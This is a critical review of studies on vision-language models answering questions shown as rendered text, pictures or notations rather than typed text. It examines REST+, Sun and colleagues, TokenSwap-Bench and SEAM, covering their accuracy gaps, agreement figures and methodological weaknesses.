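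InternVL3 14B was the most consistent model, giving the same answer to the text and all its correctly read pictures for 72.1% of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B followed at 69.4% and GPT-5-mini at 67.6%. InternVL3 14B was slightly more accurate on the pictures than on the text (82.6% against 82.1%), so comparing its accuracy on the two formats would not show that more than a quarter of the questions received conflicting answers.

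REST+ scores are lower than REST scores partly because eleven answers have to match instead of three. GPT-5-mini's agreement across all MMLU questions in REST was 85.7%. If each version had the same independent chance of producing an unusual answer, agreement across eleven versions would be about 57%. Its score on all REST+ questions was 64.8%, so the drop doesn't show that the new pictures were unusually disruptive.

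**Resolution** mattered a lot for some models, mainly because they could not read the smallest pictures. The table compares results at 50 and 200 DPI.

| Model | Exact transcriptions | Agreement, all images | Agreement, correctly read images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4% → 94.3% | 53.6% → 76.3% | 78.5% → 76.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 73.9% → 96.6% | 60.0% → 78.4% | 69.7% → 79.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% → 97.1% | 71.5% → 83.6% | 75.1% → 84.0% |
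| InternVL3 14B | 88.9% → 88.6% | 75.3% → 79.9% | 78.4% → 82.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.9% → 92.9% | 62.5% → 63.6% | 73.0% → 65.7% |

These results explain most of Claude Haiku 4.5's fall from 65.7% to 45.8% when misread pictures are included. At 50 DPI, it transcribed only 57.4% of the pictures exactly. Agreement including misread pictures was lowest for Courier New, at 54.9%, compared with over 74% for each of the other two fonts. A single misread picture can break the agreement among eleven answers, so even occasional errors lower agreement a lot. The model's average accuracy on the pictures fell much less, from 83.7% to 80.5%. When Haiku read the pictures correctly, low resolution didn't reduce its agreement.

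Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that higher resolution is associated with better agreement, even when only correctly read pictures are counted. This is true of GPT-5-mini and Mistral-Small, but six of the 15 models, including both Gemma models, had lower agreement at 200 DPI than at 50. Counting only correctly read pictures complicates the comparison, because it removes more pictures at 50 DPI and probably leaves the easier ones.

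**Font** had little effect on correctly read pictures. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than about two points between fonts, and the cursive font was no harder than the others. Sun and colleagues found much larger font effects on accuracy. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found a larger effect in *VISTA-Bench*, a comparison of typed and pictured questions. Switching from Arial to a brush-style script lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictured MMLU questions from 68.5% to 64.5%. Neither result excludes misread pictures, so an unusual font could have lowered accuracy just by being hard to read.

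**Colour** appears to help, but the design of REST+ can't establish this. Every model scored higher with at least one of six colours than with black text, and red and yellow did best. However, each question appeared in only one colour, so each colour covers about 180 questions, while the black score covers all 1,085. The questions drawn in red may just have been easier. With about 180 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of roughly six points, larger than most of the differences. And with six colours, a model could easily beat its black score in one of them by luck. Drawing the same questions in black and in every colour would test whether colour itself helps.

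### Telling the model to transcribe first

If a model works better with text, one obvious remedy is to have it write out the words before solving the problem. Chen and colleagues had reported gains from this with their extract-then-answer method, which feeds the extracted text back to the model as a new question. Van Sprang and colleagues tried a transcribe-first prompt on REST, again on correctly read images, with mixed results:

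- GPT-5-mini was the only model that improved on all four question sets, by about one point each.
- Phi-3.5 rose from 37.9% to 57.0% on ARC but fell from 48.3% to 45.2% on GSM-Symbolic.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 9 points on GSM-Symbolic and lost 5 on SoEBench.
- Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10 points on SoEBench, recovering most of its loss on images, but lost 3.5 on MMLU.
- InternVL3 2B gained 11.5 points on GSM-Symbolic and lost 24 on SoEBench.
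- DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost about 13 points on both MMLU and ARC.

Van Sprang and colleagues take this as further evidence that misreading isn't the main problem. The inconsistent results show that transcription doesn't always help, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. The extra instruction gives the model a second task and uses part of its limited output. A small model may lose track of the question or run out of space, which would hide any benefit from having the words in text.

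GPT-4V improved far more than the models in REST when it described pictured tables before adding up their numbers, but it was otherwise told to answer without any reasoning. The REST models were already working step by step, so they had less room to improve.

### Image tokens against text tokens

Storing text as images, as DeepSeek-OCR does, saves computation only if the images take up fewer tokens than the text. InternVL3 14B used about 1,600 visual tokens, regardless of image resolution, for a REST+ question that took 168 tokens as text.

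At 50 DPI, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used about a quarter fewer tokens for pictures than for text (106 on average, compared with 142) and was almost as accurate, scoring 79.7% on the pictures and 80.0% on the text. It misread more than a fifth of the pictures. On those it read correctly, it scored 81.8%, which made it the only model to be more accurate with fewer tokens. The visual token counts leave out the typed instruction that goes with each picture.

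The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same number of tokens but was less accurate on pictures at 50 DPI, scoring 67.3% on those it read correctly, compared with 70.0% on text. To exceed its text accuracy, it needed 978 visual tokens at 200 DPI. REST+ questions are all short, and these models weren't designed for compression, so the results don't rule out token savings on long documents with a specialized system.

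### Photographs, larger models and newer ones

Van Sprang and colleagues also checked whether disagreement extends beyond printed words by asking six models yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. Each position was shown as a photograph of a real board, a flat diagram and a list of pieces and squares. The models gave the same answer to all three forms 58.5% to 77.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5-mini scored 96.4% on the lists, 94.0% on the diagrams and only 61.5% on the photographs, so it had trouble mainly with the photographs and very little with the switch from text to image.

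Most of the models in REST are small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Greater size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem, though. The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 reached 80.8% agreement on REST, slightly above the 14-billion version's 78.4%, and the 72-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL did no better than the 32-billion version.

VISTA-Bench covers some larger and newer models, although it measures accuracy, not agreement. Liu and colleagues gave models 1,500 questions with the wording either typed or drawn as an image. Two thirds of the questions also came with an ordinary picture, the same in both versions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost only 1.6 points of accuracy when the words were shown as an image, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. The open model InternVL3.5, with 241 billion parameters, lost 13.7 points, but Xiaomi's much smaller MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3. Newer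 models can therefore be almost equally accurate with both forms, but not every newer or larger model is.

The result for GPT-5.2 also depends on the test. On the 500 VISTA-Bench questions without an extra picture, it scored 83.2% with text and 70.2% with images. On MMLU questions, Sun and colleagues measured 92.3% with text and 90.9% with images. The text scores differ too, so the questions, prompts or reasoning settings probably explain part of the difference between the two drops.

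## Does the model misread pictured text, or reason less about it?

When a model answers a typed question correctly but gets the same question wrong as a picture, it may have misread the picture, or it may have read everything and then reasoned less about it. Sun and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They say that models given only an image tend to skip the step-by-step working they would do for text. The evidence is good for a few models on maths problems. But the wording of the prompts probably accounts for some of the largest drops, and models that do show their working still score a few points lower on images.

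### Separating reading from reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Five of their seven tests exist only as text: MMLU, ARC, HumanEval, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (the grade-school maths word problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based). They drew these questions in black on a white canvas. The other two tests use real documents, with questions about scientific papers in QASPER and Wikipedia passages in SQuAD.

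The models received the questions in five input modes:

- **Pure text:** everything is typed.
- **Pure image:** the picture contains both the question and the instruction on how to format the answer.
- **Instruction plus image:** the picture contains the question, and the instruction is typed.
- **One-pass transcription:** a typed instruction tells the model to copy out the text in the picture and then solve the problem, all in one reply.
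- **Two-pass transcription:** the model only copies out the text. It then receives its own transcript as a new typed question.

The two-pass mode separates reading errors from reasoning errors. A model that fails because it misreads the picture will make the same mistakes in its transcript, so it should also fail when it works from the transcript. If its accuracy instead returns to the level of typed text, it can read the picture well enough, and the loss must arise when it solves the problem directly from the image. The one-pass mode tests whether writing out the words helps while the model is still working from the picture.

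The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Pure text | Pure image | Instruction plus image | One-pass | Two-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
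| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on text and 30.7% on images, but 94.8% on its own transcripts of the images, so it could read almost all the problems. InternVL3-8B likewise rose from 42.5% on images to 87.9% on its transcripts. No other model lost more than a point in the pure-image mode, and GPT-5.2 lost nothing.

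The other tests shown as images produced fewer large drops. InternVL3-8B lost 26 points on MMLU and Pixtral-12B lost 23 on ARC, but no other model lost more than 9 points on MMLU, ARC or GPQA. On HumanEval, four of the seven models did better with images than with text, although the test has only 164 problems. Three models scored zero on HumanEval when they answered from their own transcripts. Sun and colleagues suggest that transcription loses the indentation Python depends on, so a low two-pass score can have causes other than misread words.

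### The evidence for skipped reasoning

The most direct evidence is reply length. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters per reply on text and 32 on images, while Pixtral-12B averaged 115 and 23. The paper's headline claim that outputs are 5 to 19 times shorter on images matches these two models.

In one GSM8K problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. When given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that she had six miles and one hour left, and answered 6. When given it as an image, it replied only "12". Sun and colleagues report 618 characters as both the model's average text reply length and the length of this one text reply, so the figure may not be a true average. Pixtral-12B is a weaker example, because its text replies, at 115 characters, already leave little room for working, and it scored slightly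 higher on GSM8K with images.

To classify the models' mistakes, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose labels for a sample of wrong answers. People reviewed each proposed change to the labels and grouped the labels into categories, which the team applied to 4,195 errors. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers conclude that images don't impair a model's knowledge or logic but lead it to do less of the working that would catch arithmetic mistakes.

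The error counts don't establish this, because they are shares of errors rather than of questions. If a model makes twice as many errors on images and the share of reasoning errors stays the same, it makes twice as many reasoning errors. A classifier also can't easily tell from a bare "12" whether the model miscalculated, guessed or misread a number. The published classification prompt has no category for misreading a picture. The closest category is misreading the question, which the prompt describes as "rarely used".

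Sun and colleagues also found that transcription quality hardly predicted accuracy. Across model–test pairs, the correlation between word error rate and accuracy was −0.238. They describe this as accuracy on pure images in the main text, but as accuracy in the two-pass mode in the appendix. In either case, the correlation could be weak even if misreading mattered, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. GPQA, for example, is hard however well a model reads it. Comparing transcription errors with the accuracy *lost* relative to text would be more informative.

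A training result better supports the idea that the model reasons less about pictured text. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on pictures of problems paired with its own solutions to the typed versions, its pure-image score on GSM8K rose to 92.7%. The training did not change the image encoder, so the encoder must already have been passing on enough information to solve the problems. The researchers describe their case for skipped reasoning as not fully causal.

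### How much of the drop comes from the prompt?

Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems when the instruction and the problem were both in the image, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem stayed in the image. Because the problem was an image both times, the switch from text to image can't explain the drop.

The typed prompt told the model to follow the instruction in the image, even though the image now contained only the problem. It also told the model to enclose "only the final answer" in a pair of tags. This allows working outside the tags, but a model could easily treat it as a request for the answer alone. None of the published example prompts for GSM8K included a request for working, so the amount was left up to each model. On the multiple-choice tests, with the same typed instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on images was within 3 points of its accuracy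 on text.

Skipping reasoning steps may not be enough to explain Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score of 4.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B gave very short replies to the problems shown as images and still solved 30.7% of them, and GPT-4V solved 40% of typed word problems when Zhang and colleagues forbade reasoning steps. Some of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers may have been correct but in a form that the scoring program couldn't extract.

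The scores on typed text also suggest a flaw in the prompts or scoring. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 19.5% of the typed GSM8K problems. In REST, where van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, it solved 84.4% of the similar GSM-Symbolic problems as text and 82.1% as images. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of the GSM8K problems from typed text but 55.1% from its own transcripts of them. A transcript can't contain more of the problem than the original, so something else about the prompt or the reply must have changed.

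On MMLU, InternVL3.5-8B scored 64.0% on the typed questions and 80.8% on its transcripts of the pictured questions, likely because the instructions differed. In the published example, the typed version tells the model to respond with "just the letter" of the correct answer, but the picture doesn't include that line. The transcript would then lack it too, leaving the model freer to reason. If so, the typed score underestimates what the model can do with text, and the comparison between text and image also compares two different instructions.

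One-pass transcription has a clearer scoring problem. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B both scored 0% on ARC in this mode, although guessing on a four-option test would give about 25%. InternVL3-8B had scored 90.3% on the pure images. Sun and colleagues infer that transcribing and then reasoning in one reply is not a natural way for current models to work. It is more likely that the scoring program found no usable answers, in which case the zeros are almost no evidence about the models' reasoning.

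The GSM8K results therefore mix at least two effects: models reason less about images, and they reply in a form that the program can't score.

### What remains when models show their working

In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) ran a similar comparison but asked for step-by-step reasoning in every mode. They ran each condition three times on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

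| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

They split the accuracy gap into two parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{text}} - \text{acc}_{\text{image}} = (\text{acc}_{\text{text}} - \text{acc}_{\text{transcript}}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{transcript}} - \text{acc}_{\text{image}}).$$

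The first part is the loss from using a transcript instead of the original text, and it was close to zero or negative for all four models. The second part is the further loss from solving the problem directly from the image. It averaged 8.1 points, more than the total drop of 7.2, because on average the models did slightly better on their transcripts than on the original text.

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 4.7 points on MATH-500, compared with 63 on GSM8K. The two tests differ, but MATH-500 is harder for this model, so Qwen should have more chances to go wrong. The much smaller drop suggests that asking the model to show its working removes most of the gap, as the skipped-reasoning explanation predicts. That explanation also fits GPT-4V, whose gap on word problems nearly vanished when it couldn't show its working for either text or images.

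Lau and colleagues report that differences in output length don't explain the remaining gap, and some of their examples contain plenty of working. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to solve $3^{2x} + 19 = 10^x$. When given the text, it tried 1, then 2, and found that 2 was right. Given the picture, it copied the equation correctly, worked through seven steps of substitution and answered 1. In another example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out from a picture that 4 must be raised to the power 3/2 to give 8, but gave its final answer as $4^{3/2}$ instead of 3/2. Even with step-by-step prompts, part of the gap may come from how models present their answers.

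Lau and colleagues argue that misreading is a minor cause because 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on images were to problems it had transcribed correctly. That percentage is less informative than it looks because the model transcribed 97% of the problems correctly, so most of its errors were bound to be among them. The model also got about 122 problems wrong as typed text and 144 as images, and up to 11 of the 22 extra errors could have come from misread problems. The near-perfect recovery on transcripts is better evidence, but it shows only that the model can read a picture when reading is its whole task.

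Newer models also lose accuracy when questions are shown as images, with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B losing an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA. The published comparison doesn't include these models' own transcripts of the images, so misreading could explain more of their loss, particularly if the science questions contain notation that is hard to read.

Step-by-step prompts don't always keep the gap between text and images small. In REST, van Sprang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to reason through GSM-Symbolic problems and counted only the ones it had transcribed correctly. It still scored 79.4% when the problems were text and 50.5% when they were images.

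### The dispute over fonts

Sun and colleagues also rendered the questions in a standard font, the same font with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font. The choice of style changed accuracy by up to 47 points. Handwriting lowered accuracy the most, while inverted colours and the monospaced font had little effect.

They say this contradicts REST+, in which font had little effect, and suggest the studies differ because REST+ measured consistency rather than accuracy. But the small effect van Sprang and colleagues reported was on accuracy.

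A more likely explanation is that REST+ left pictures the model misread out of its font comparison, while Sun and colleagues counted every picture and included a handwriting font. Both studies found that ordinary printed fonts make little difference. For handwriting, misreading seems a more likely cause than skipped reasoning, and transcription scores for each font would test this.

On ARC, most models kept their accuracy when Sun and colleagues shrank the pictures to half size, but their accuracy fell sharply at smaller sizes. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adapts to image resolution, was unaffected.

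### Real pages and drawn text

If models struggle with questions drawn as images because such pictures are rare in their training data, they should do better on real documents. Results on QASPER seem to confirm this: all five models in the main comparison did better on page images of scientific papers than on the papers' text, by 10 to 34 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to the many documents in the models' training data.

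However, the page images included the papers' figures and tables, which the text version lacked. The researchers say they removed questions that depended on these, but their appendix repeats the main comparison's scores under the label "figure/table-dependent questions". Either the label is wrong or the main comparison used the questions they meant to exclude. The scores fit the second possibility. For the three models with clear results in both sets, text accuracy was 3.5 to 5.1 points lower on these questions than on the full test, while pure-image accuracy changed by about 2 points at most.

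The missing figures can't explain the whole advantage, because accuracy was also far higher when the researchers drew the QASPER text as artificial images than when it was typed. The table gives accuracy in percent on the full test, with the images in the pure-image mode.

| Model | Typed text | Real pages | Drawn text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.2 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
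| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.1 | 55.3 | 63.0 |

Three models scored less than a point higher on real pages than on drawn text, and InternVL3-8B scored higher on drawn text. The natural look of the pages therefore explains very little of the gain. Something probably lowered the typed scores, perhaps the prompt or the handling of very long inputs. The table may contain a copying error, since the drawn-text scores of GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are identical to two decimal places.

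On SQuAD, most models did worse with screenshots than with text. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95.0% to 85.5% and InternVL3.5-8B from 98.0% to 86.0%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 80.0% to 83.5%. With only 100 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The largest reported fall, GPT-5.2's from 97.5% to 71.7%, is doubtful because the lower figure is identical to the model's score for word overlap with the reference answer. One of the two is probably a copying error.

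The text and image versions of SQuAD did not match exactly either. Sun and colleagues took screenshots of Wikipedia pages and aligned them by hand with the test's older passages. In their published example, about the names of the French and Indian War, several sentences are worded differently in the two versions. This matters especially for SQuAD because some of its questions are meant to have no answer in the passage, and a rewritten page could contain one.

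## What happens when pictures of things replace the words for them?

When Hua and colleagues replaced words in exam questions with pictures of what the words name, all 42 models they tested became less accurate, by 19.6 percentage points on average. In TokenSwap-Bench, a model has to recognise a picture of cards, whereas in REST and the other tests of rendered text it only has to read the word "cards" from an image.

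### How the benchmark works

The questions come from MMLU. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out words and short phrases that a picture could stand for, mostly concrete nouns, in each question and its answer options. An image generator drew a picture for each one, and the rest of the question stayed typed. Hua and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0 Flash for three filters:

- **Validity:** The model looked at one picture at a time, with all the other words restored, and judged whether the picture kept the meaning of the sentence.
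- **Importance:** The model answered the typed question with and without the chosen words. A question stayed in only if the model was right with them and wrong without them.
- **Recoverability:** The model wrote a caption for each picture and answered the question with the captions in place of the pictures. It had to be right again.

This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, or about 4.6 per question.

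In Hua and colleagues' human check, two people identified about 90% of the pictured concepts. Hua and colleagues call this measure conservative, but it probably overstates how recognizable the pictures are, because the people chose from four options and the wrong ones were often easy to rule out. Even at 90%, more than a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person misidentifies, if errors were spread evenly. The true share is probably lower, because the errors clustered in specialist subjects such as virology and chemistry.

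Hua and colleagues also collected existing images from the web for 376 questions. Models scored 4.6 points lower with these than with the generated pictures, probably because web images contain more distracting detail.

### How much accuracy falls

The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 92.5% to 88.4%, to 47.4 points for InternVL2-8B, which fell from 76.7% to 29.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most picture versions, 92.6%, although it lost more points than Gemini 3 Flash (5.7). The newest models in the test date from early 2026.

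The gap averaged 13.5 points across nine models for questions with one picture and about 20 points for questions with several. It was larger in history, law and medicine than in maths and physics, where the answer often depends on numbers that were still given as text.

Guessing hides part of the loss for weak models, because a model that starts not far above the 25% expected from guessing has little room to fall. LLaVA-OV-0.5B, a very small open model, fell from 40.9% to 24.7%. This drop of 16.2 points is smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version's 40.9 points only because the small model started closer to 25%. Hua and colleagues also made picture versions of 73 GSM8K word problems, which have no options to guess from. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered only three or four fewer questions correctly.

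The benchmark measures accuracy and not agreement, so more answers may have changed than the gaps show.

### Reading a word and recognising a thing

Adding pictures makes the input longer and sends part of the question through the image encoder. Either change could lower accuracy, even if the model recognised every picture. Hua and colleagues tested both possibilities on nine models. In the blank-image control, they restored all the words and put white images of the same size before the question. In the rendered-word control, they replaced each picture with an image of the word itself. The table gives accuracy in percent.

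| Model | Text | Text with blank images | Rendered words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
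| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

Blank images changed accuracy by no more than one point, so length alone does not explain the gap. Words rendered as images lowered the first seven models' accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points, but most of their loss appeared only when pictures of the things replaced the words. These models can therefore read part of a sentence through the image encoder, but they have trouble connecting a picture to the right concept. The last two models were already close to guessing with rendered words, so their results are weak evidence of how well they recognise things.

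To get from a picture to the right concept, the model has to identify the thing, choose the name that fits the question (the same picture might mean "cards", "poker" or "aces") and recall what it knows about it. Showing the word as an image gives the model the exact name, so this control can't isolate the step that fails. Having each model caption the pictures and then answer from its own captions would help to isolate it.

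Older models often failed to answer questions about a pictured thing even when they had identified it. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4V. They kept a question only if the model had correctly identified the picture and had answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. The models then correctly answered 84.7% of the questions that named the thing, but only 42.1% of those that just showed it. In the simplest task, which was to add or multiply using a digit, they were right 98.7% of the time when the digit was typed and 31.3% of the time when it was handwritten in an image. The prompts told the models to answer directly, so they could not write down the name or digit first. The selection also favoured text, since a question was kept only if the model had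 answered it correctly with the name provided.

Misidentification seems to cause most of the errors in newer models that reason before answering. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about a person, place or other entity that the models could identify only from a picture. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors came from mistaking the entity for another one. When given the name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of these failed questions correctly.

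Min and colleagues retested the models only on the questions they had failed, so the second figure isn't an accuracy gap. The models might have failed some questions with the name that they had answered correctly from the picture. Their word choice was also partly random, so some failures would have disappeared on a rerun with the same picture.

A further experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that models often fail to use knowledge they have. They took questions about what a picture shows, chose those a model answered correctly only some of the time, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning just before it named a wrong candidate. Compared with inserting nothing, a general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and a distinctive detail raised it by 13.3 points. In a satellite image of the Dead Sea, for example, the detail would be the rectangular evaporation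 ponds at the southern end. A stronger model that knew the answer wrote these hints, so the gain shows how much noticing the right detail could help, but a model working alone may not notice it.

### Reasoning, prompting and scale

In TokenSwap-Bench, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. Most of the reasoning models are also recent proprietary systems, so the averages partly compare new models with old ones. Qwen3-VL allows a fairer comparison because it comes in an ordinary and a "Thinking" version of the same size. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.1 points and the Thinking one lost 12.0. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the losses were 18.4 and 10.9. The Thinking versions also scored much higher on text and lost a smaller share of that score, about 12–13% compared with 26–27%.

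The standard prompt told models to reply with just a letter, so the ordinary versions had little room to reason. To see whether this explained the difference, Hua and colleagues gave three ordinary models prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, included worked examples, or did both. Accuracy rose on both text and pictures, but the gap between them did not shrink consistently. Asking for steps widened it by about 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and narrowed it by a similar amount for the 8-billion-parameter version.

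By contrast, when maths problems are presented as images, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to show its working seems to remove most of the gap. The model could already read these problems. When the difficulty is recognising a picture, asking a model to reason step by step doesn't tell it what to look for.

Hua and colleagues conclude that the advantage of reasoning models probably comes from their training. The Qwen3-VL pairs support this, although the trained models may have done better because they reasoned for longer than the prompted ones. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to pick up a telling detail and revise its first answer.

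Greater scale helps less. Among open non-reasoning models with published estimates of training compute, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller, and compute explained just a quarter of the variation ($R^2 = 0.253$). The correlation is much stronger when the gap is measured as a share of the text score. That share fell by 7.9 points for each tenfold increase in compute ($R^2 = 0.811$).

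The guessing floor probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The 1-, 8- and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 lost 43%, 35% and 27% of their text scores, so the larger models lost proportionally less, although the losses in points (21.8, 27.6 and 25.8) show no such trend. The benefit of scale is therefore steadier than it looks from the 2.8 points, but scale still closes the gap slowly. Hua and colleagues expect the trend to hold for newer frontier models, but they had no compute figures for those.

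### Did the choice of questions enlarge the gap?

TokenSwap-Bench includes only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text. This could inflate the gap between text and pictures, because it leaves out questions that are easier to answer with pictures.

In the earlier worked example, the model was right on 85 of 100 questions as text and 75 as images, a gap of 10 points. Keeping only the 85 questions it solved as text would have widened the gap to 18 points, with scores of 100% on text and 82% on images (70 of 85). This is the extreme case of the bias, because the same model is used to select the questions and is then tested on them. Hua and colleagues avoided it by leaving Gemini 2.0 Flash out of their results. A weaker bias may remain, because questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others. GPT-5.2 solved 97.2% of the typed questions here, compared with the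 92.3% that Sun and colleagues measured on MMLU.

To check whether the choice of filtering model mattered, Hua and colleagues repeated the importance and recoverability filters with GPT-5-mini. On the new set of 1,390 questions, nine models kept exactly the same order from the smallest gap to the largest, but the gap grew for eight of them. The average gap rose from 16.9 to 19.0 points. Gemini 3 Flash went from 4.2 to 7.7 points, leaving it almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 8.1 and GPT-5.1 at 8.5. The nine models ranged from very strong to very weak, which makes the stable order less impressive.

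Changing the filtering model can't reveal a bias in the rule itself, because questions were still kept only if the new model, GPT-5-mini, answered the text version correctly. A better test would select questions without considering whether any model solved them, or include questions that a model solved only with pictures. Such questions exist because a picture can reveal more than a name. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a person in the French national team's uniform, which helps a model answer what language that person speaks.

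The rendered-word results suggest that selection bias isn't the main cause of the gap. They come from the same selected questions. If the selection alone made any change of form look harmful, rendered words should have lowered accuracy about as much as pictures did, but they hardly lowered it for most of the models.

The other filters also affect the size of the gap. The importance filter probably enlarges it by keeping questions where misunderstanding a picture matters most, while the recoverability filter probably reduces it by removing unclear pictures. The average loss of 19.6 points therefore applies to this set of questions, and ordinary questions with a few pictures in them could show a smaller one.

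### Chessboards, molecules, sheet music and graphs

*SEAM* avoids the ambiguity of pictures by using standard notations. It has 3,200 four-option questions, covering four tasks in each of chess, chemistry, music and graphs. A model might have to find a legal move from a FEN string or a board diagram, or count the carbon atoms in a molecule from a SMILES string or a structural drawing. The instructions and answer options are always given as text, and models are prompted to reason step by step.

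The 21 models in the 2025 study gave the same answer to both forms for 28.7% to 63.0% of the questions. With accuracies of $a$ on text and $b$ on images, and the same assumption about chance errors as in CAPA, the agreement expected by chance on four-option questions is

$$ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}.$$

*SEAM* plots this baseline for equal text and image accuracies. The last column below uses each model's actual accuracies instead. All figures are percentages.

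| Model | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.9 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 25.4 |

Agreement was only 3 to 13 points above chance for these models, so knowing how a model answered the text version would barely help predict its answer to the image. But part of the disagreement arises because the models can't do some of the tasks from images. GPT-5 solved 80.6% of the music questions from ABC notation but only 34.3% from sheet music, which is not far above guessing.

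The gap depended heavily on the subject. Text had its largest advantage in graph problems, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.4% with adjacency matrices and 39.4% with drawings. In chess, more than half of the models did better with the diagram. In chemistry, only two of the 21 models, both small, did better with drawings, and GPT-5 scored 15 points lower with them. These scores don't support *SEAM*'s description of images as often equal or slightly better in chemistry.

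*SEAM* attributes the errors to two problems of perception. The first affects text, because a tokenizer can split a notation in the wrong places. In one molecule's text notation, each "c" stands for one carbon atom, but the tokenizer merged several of them into single tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted seven carbon atoms instead of eleven. It counted correctly from the drawing. However, when the researchers split chess strings into their proper symbols, the same model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the model had never learned to use the new tokens. That is possible, but the evidence that tokenization causes the errors remains weak.

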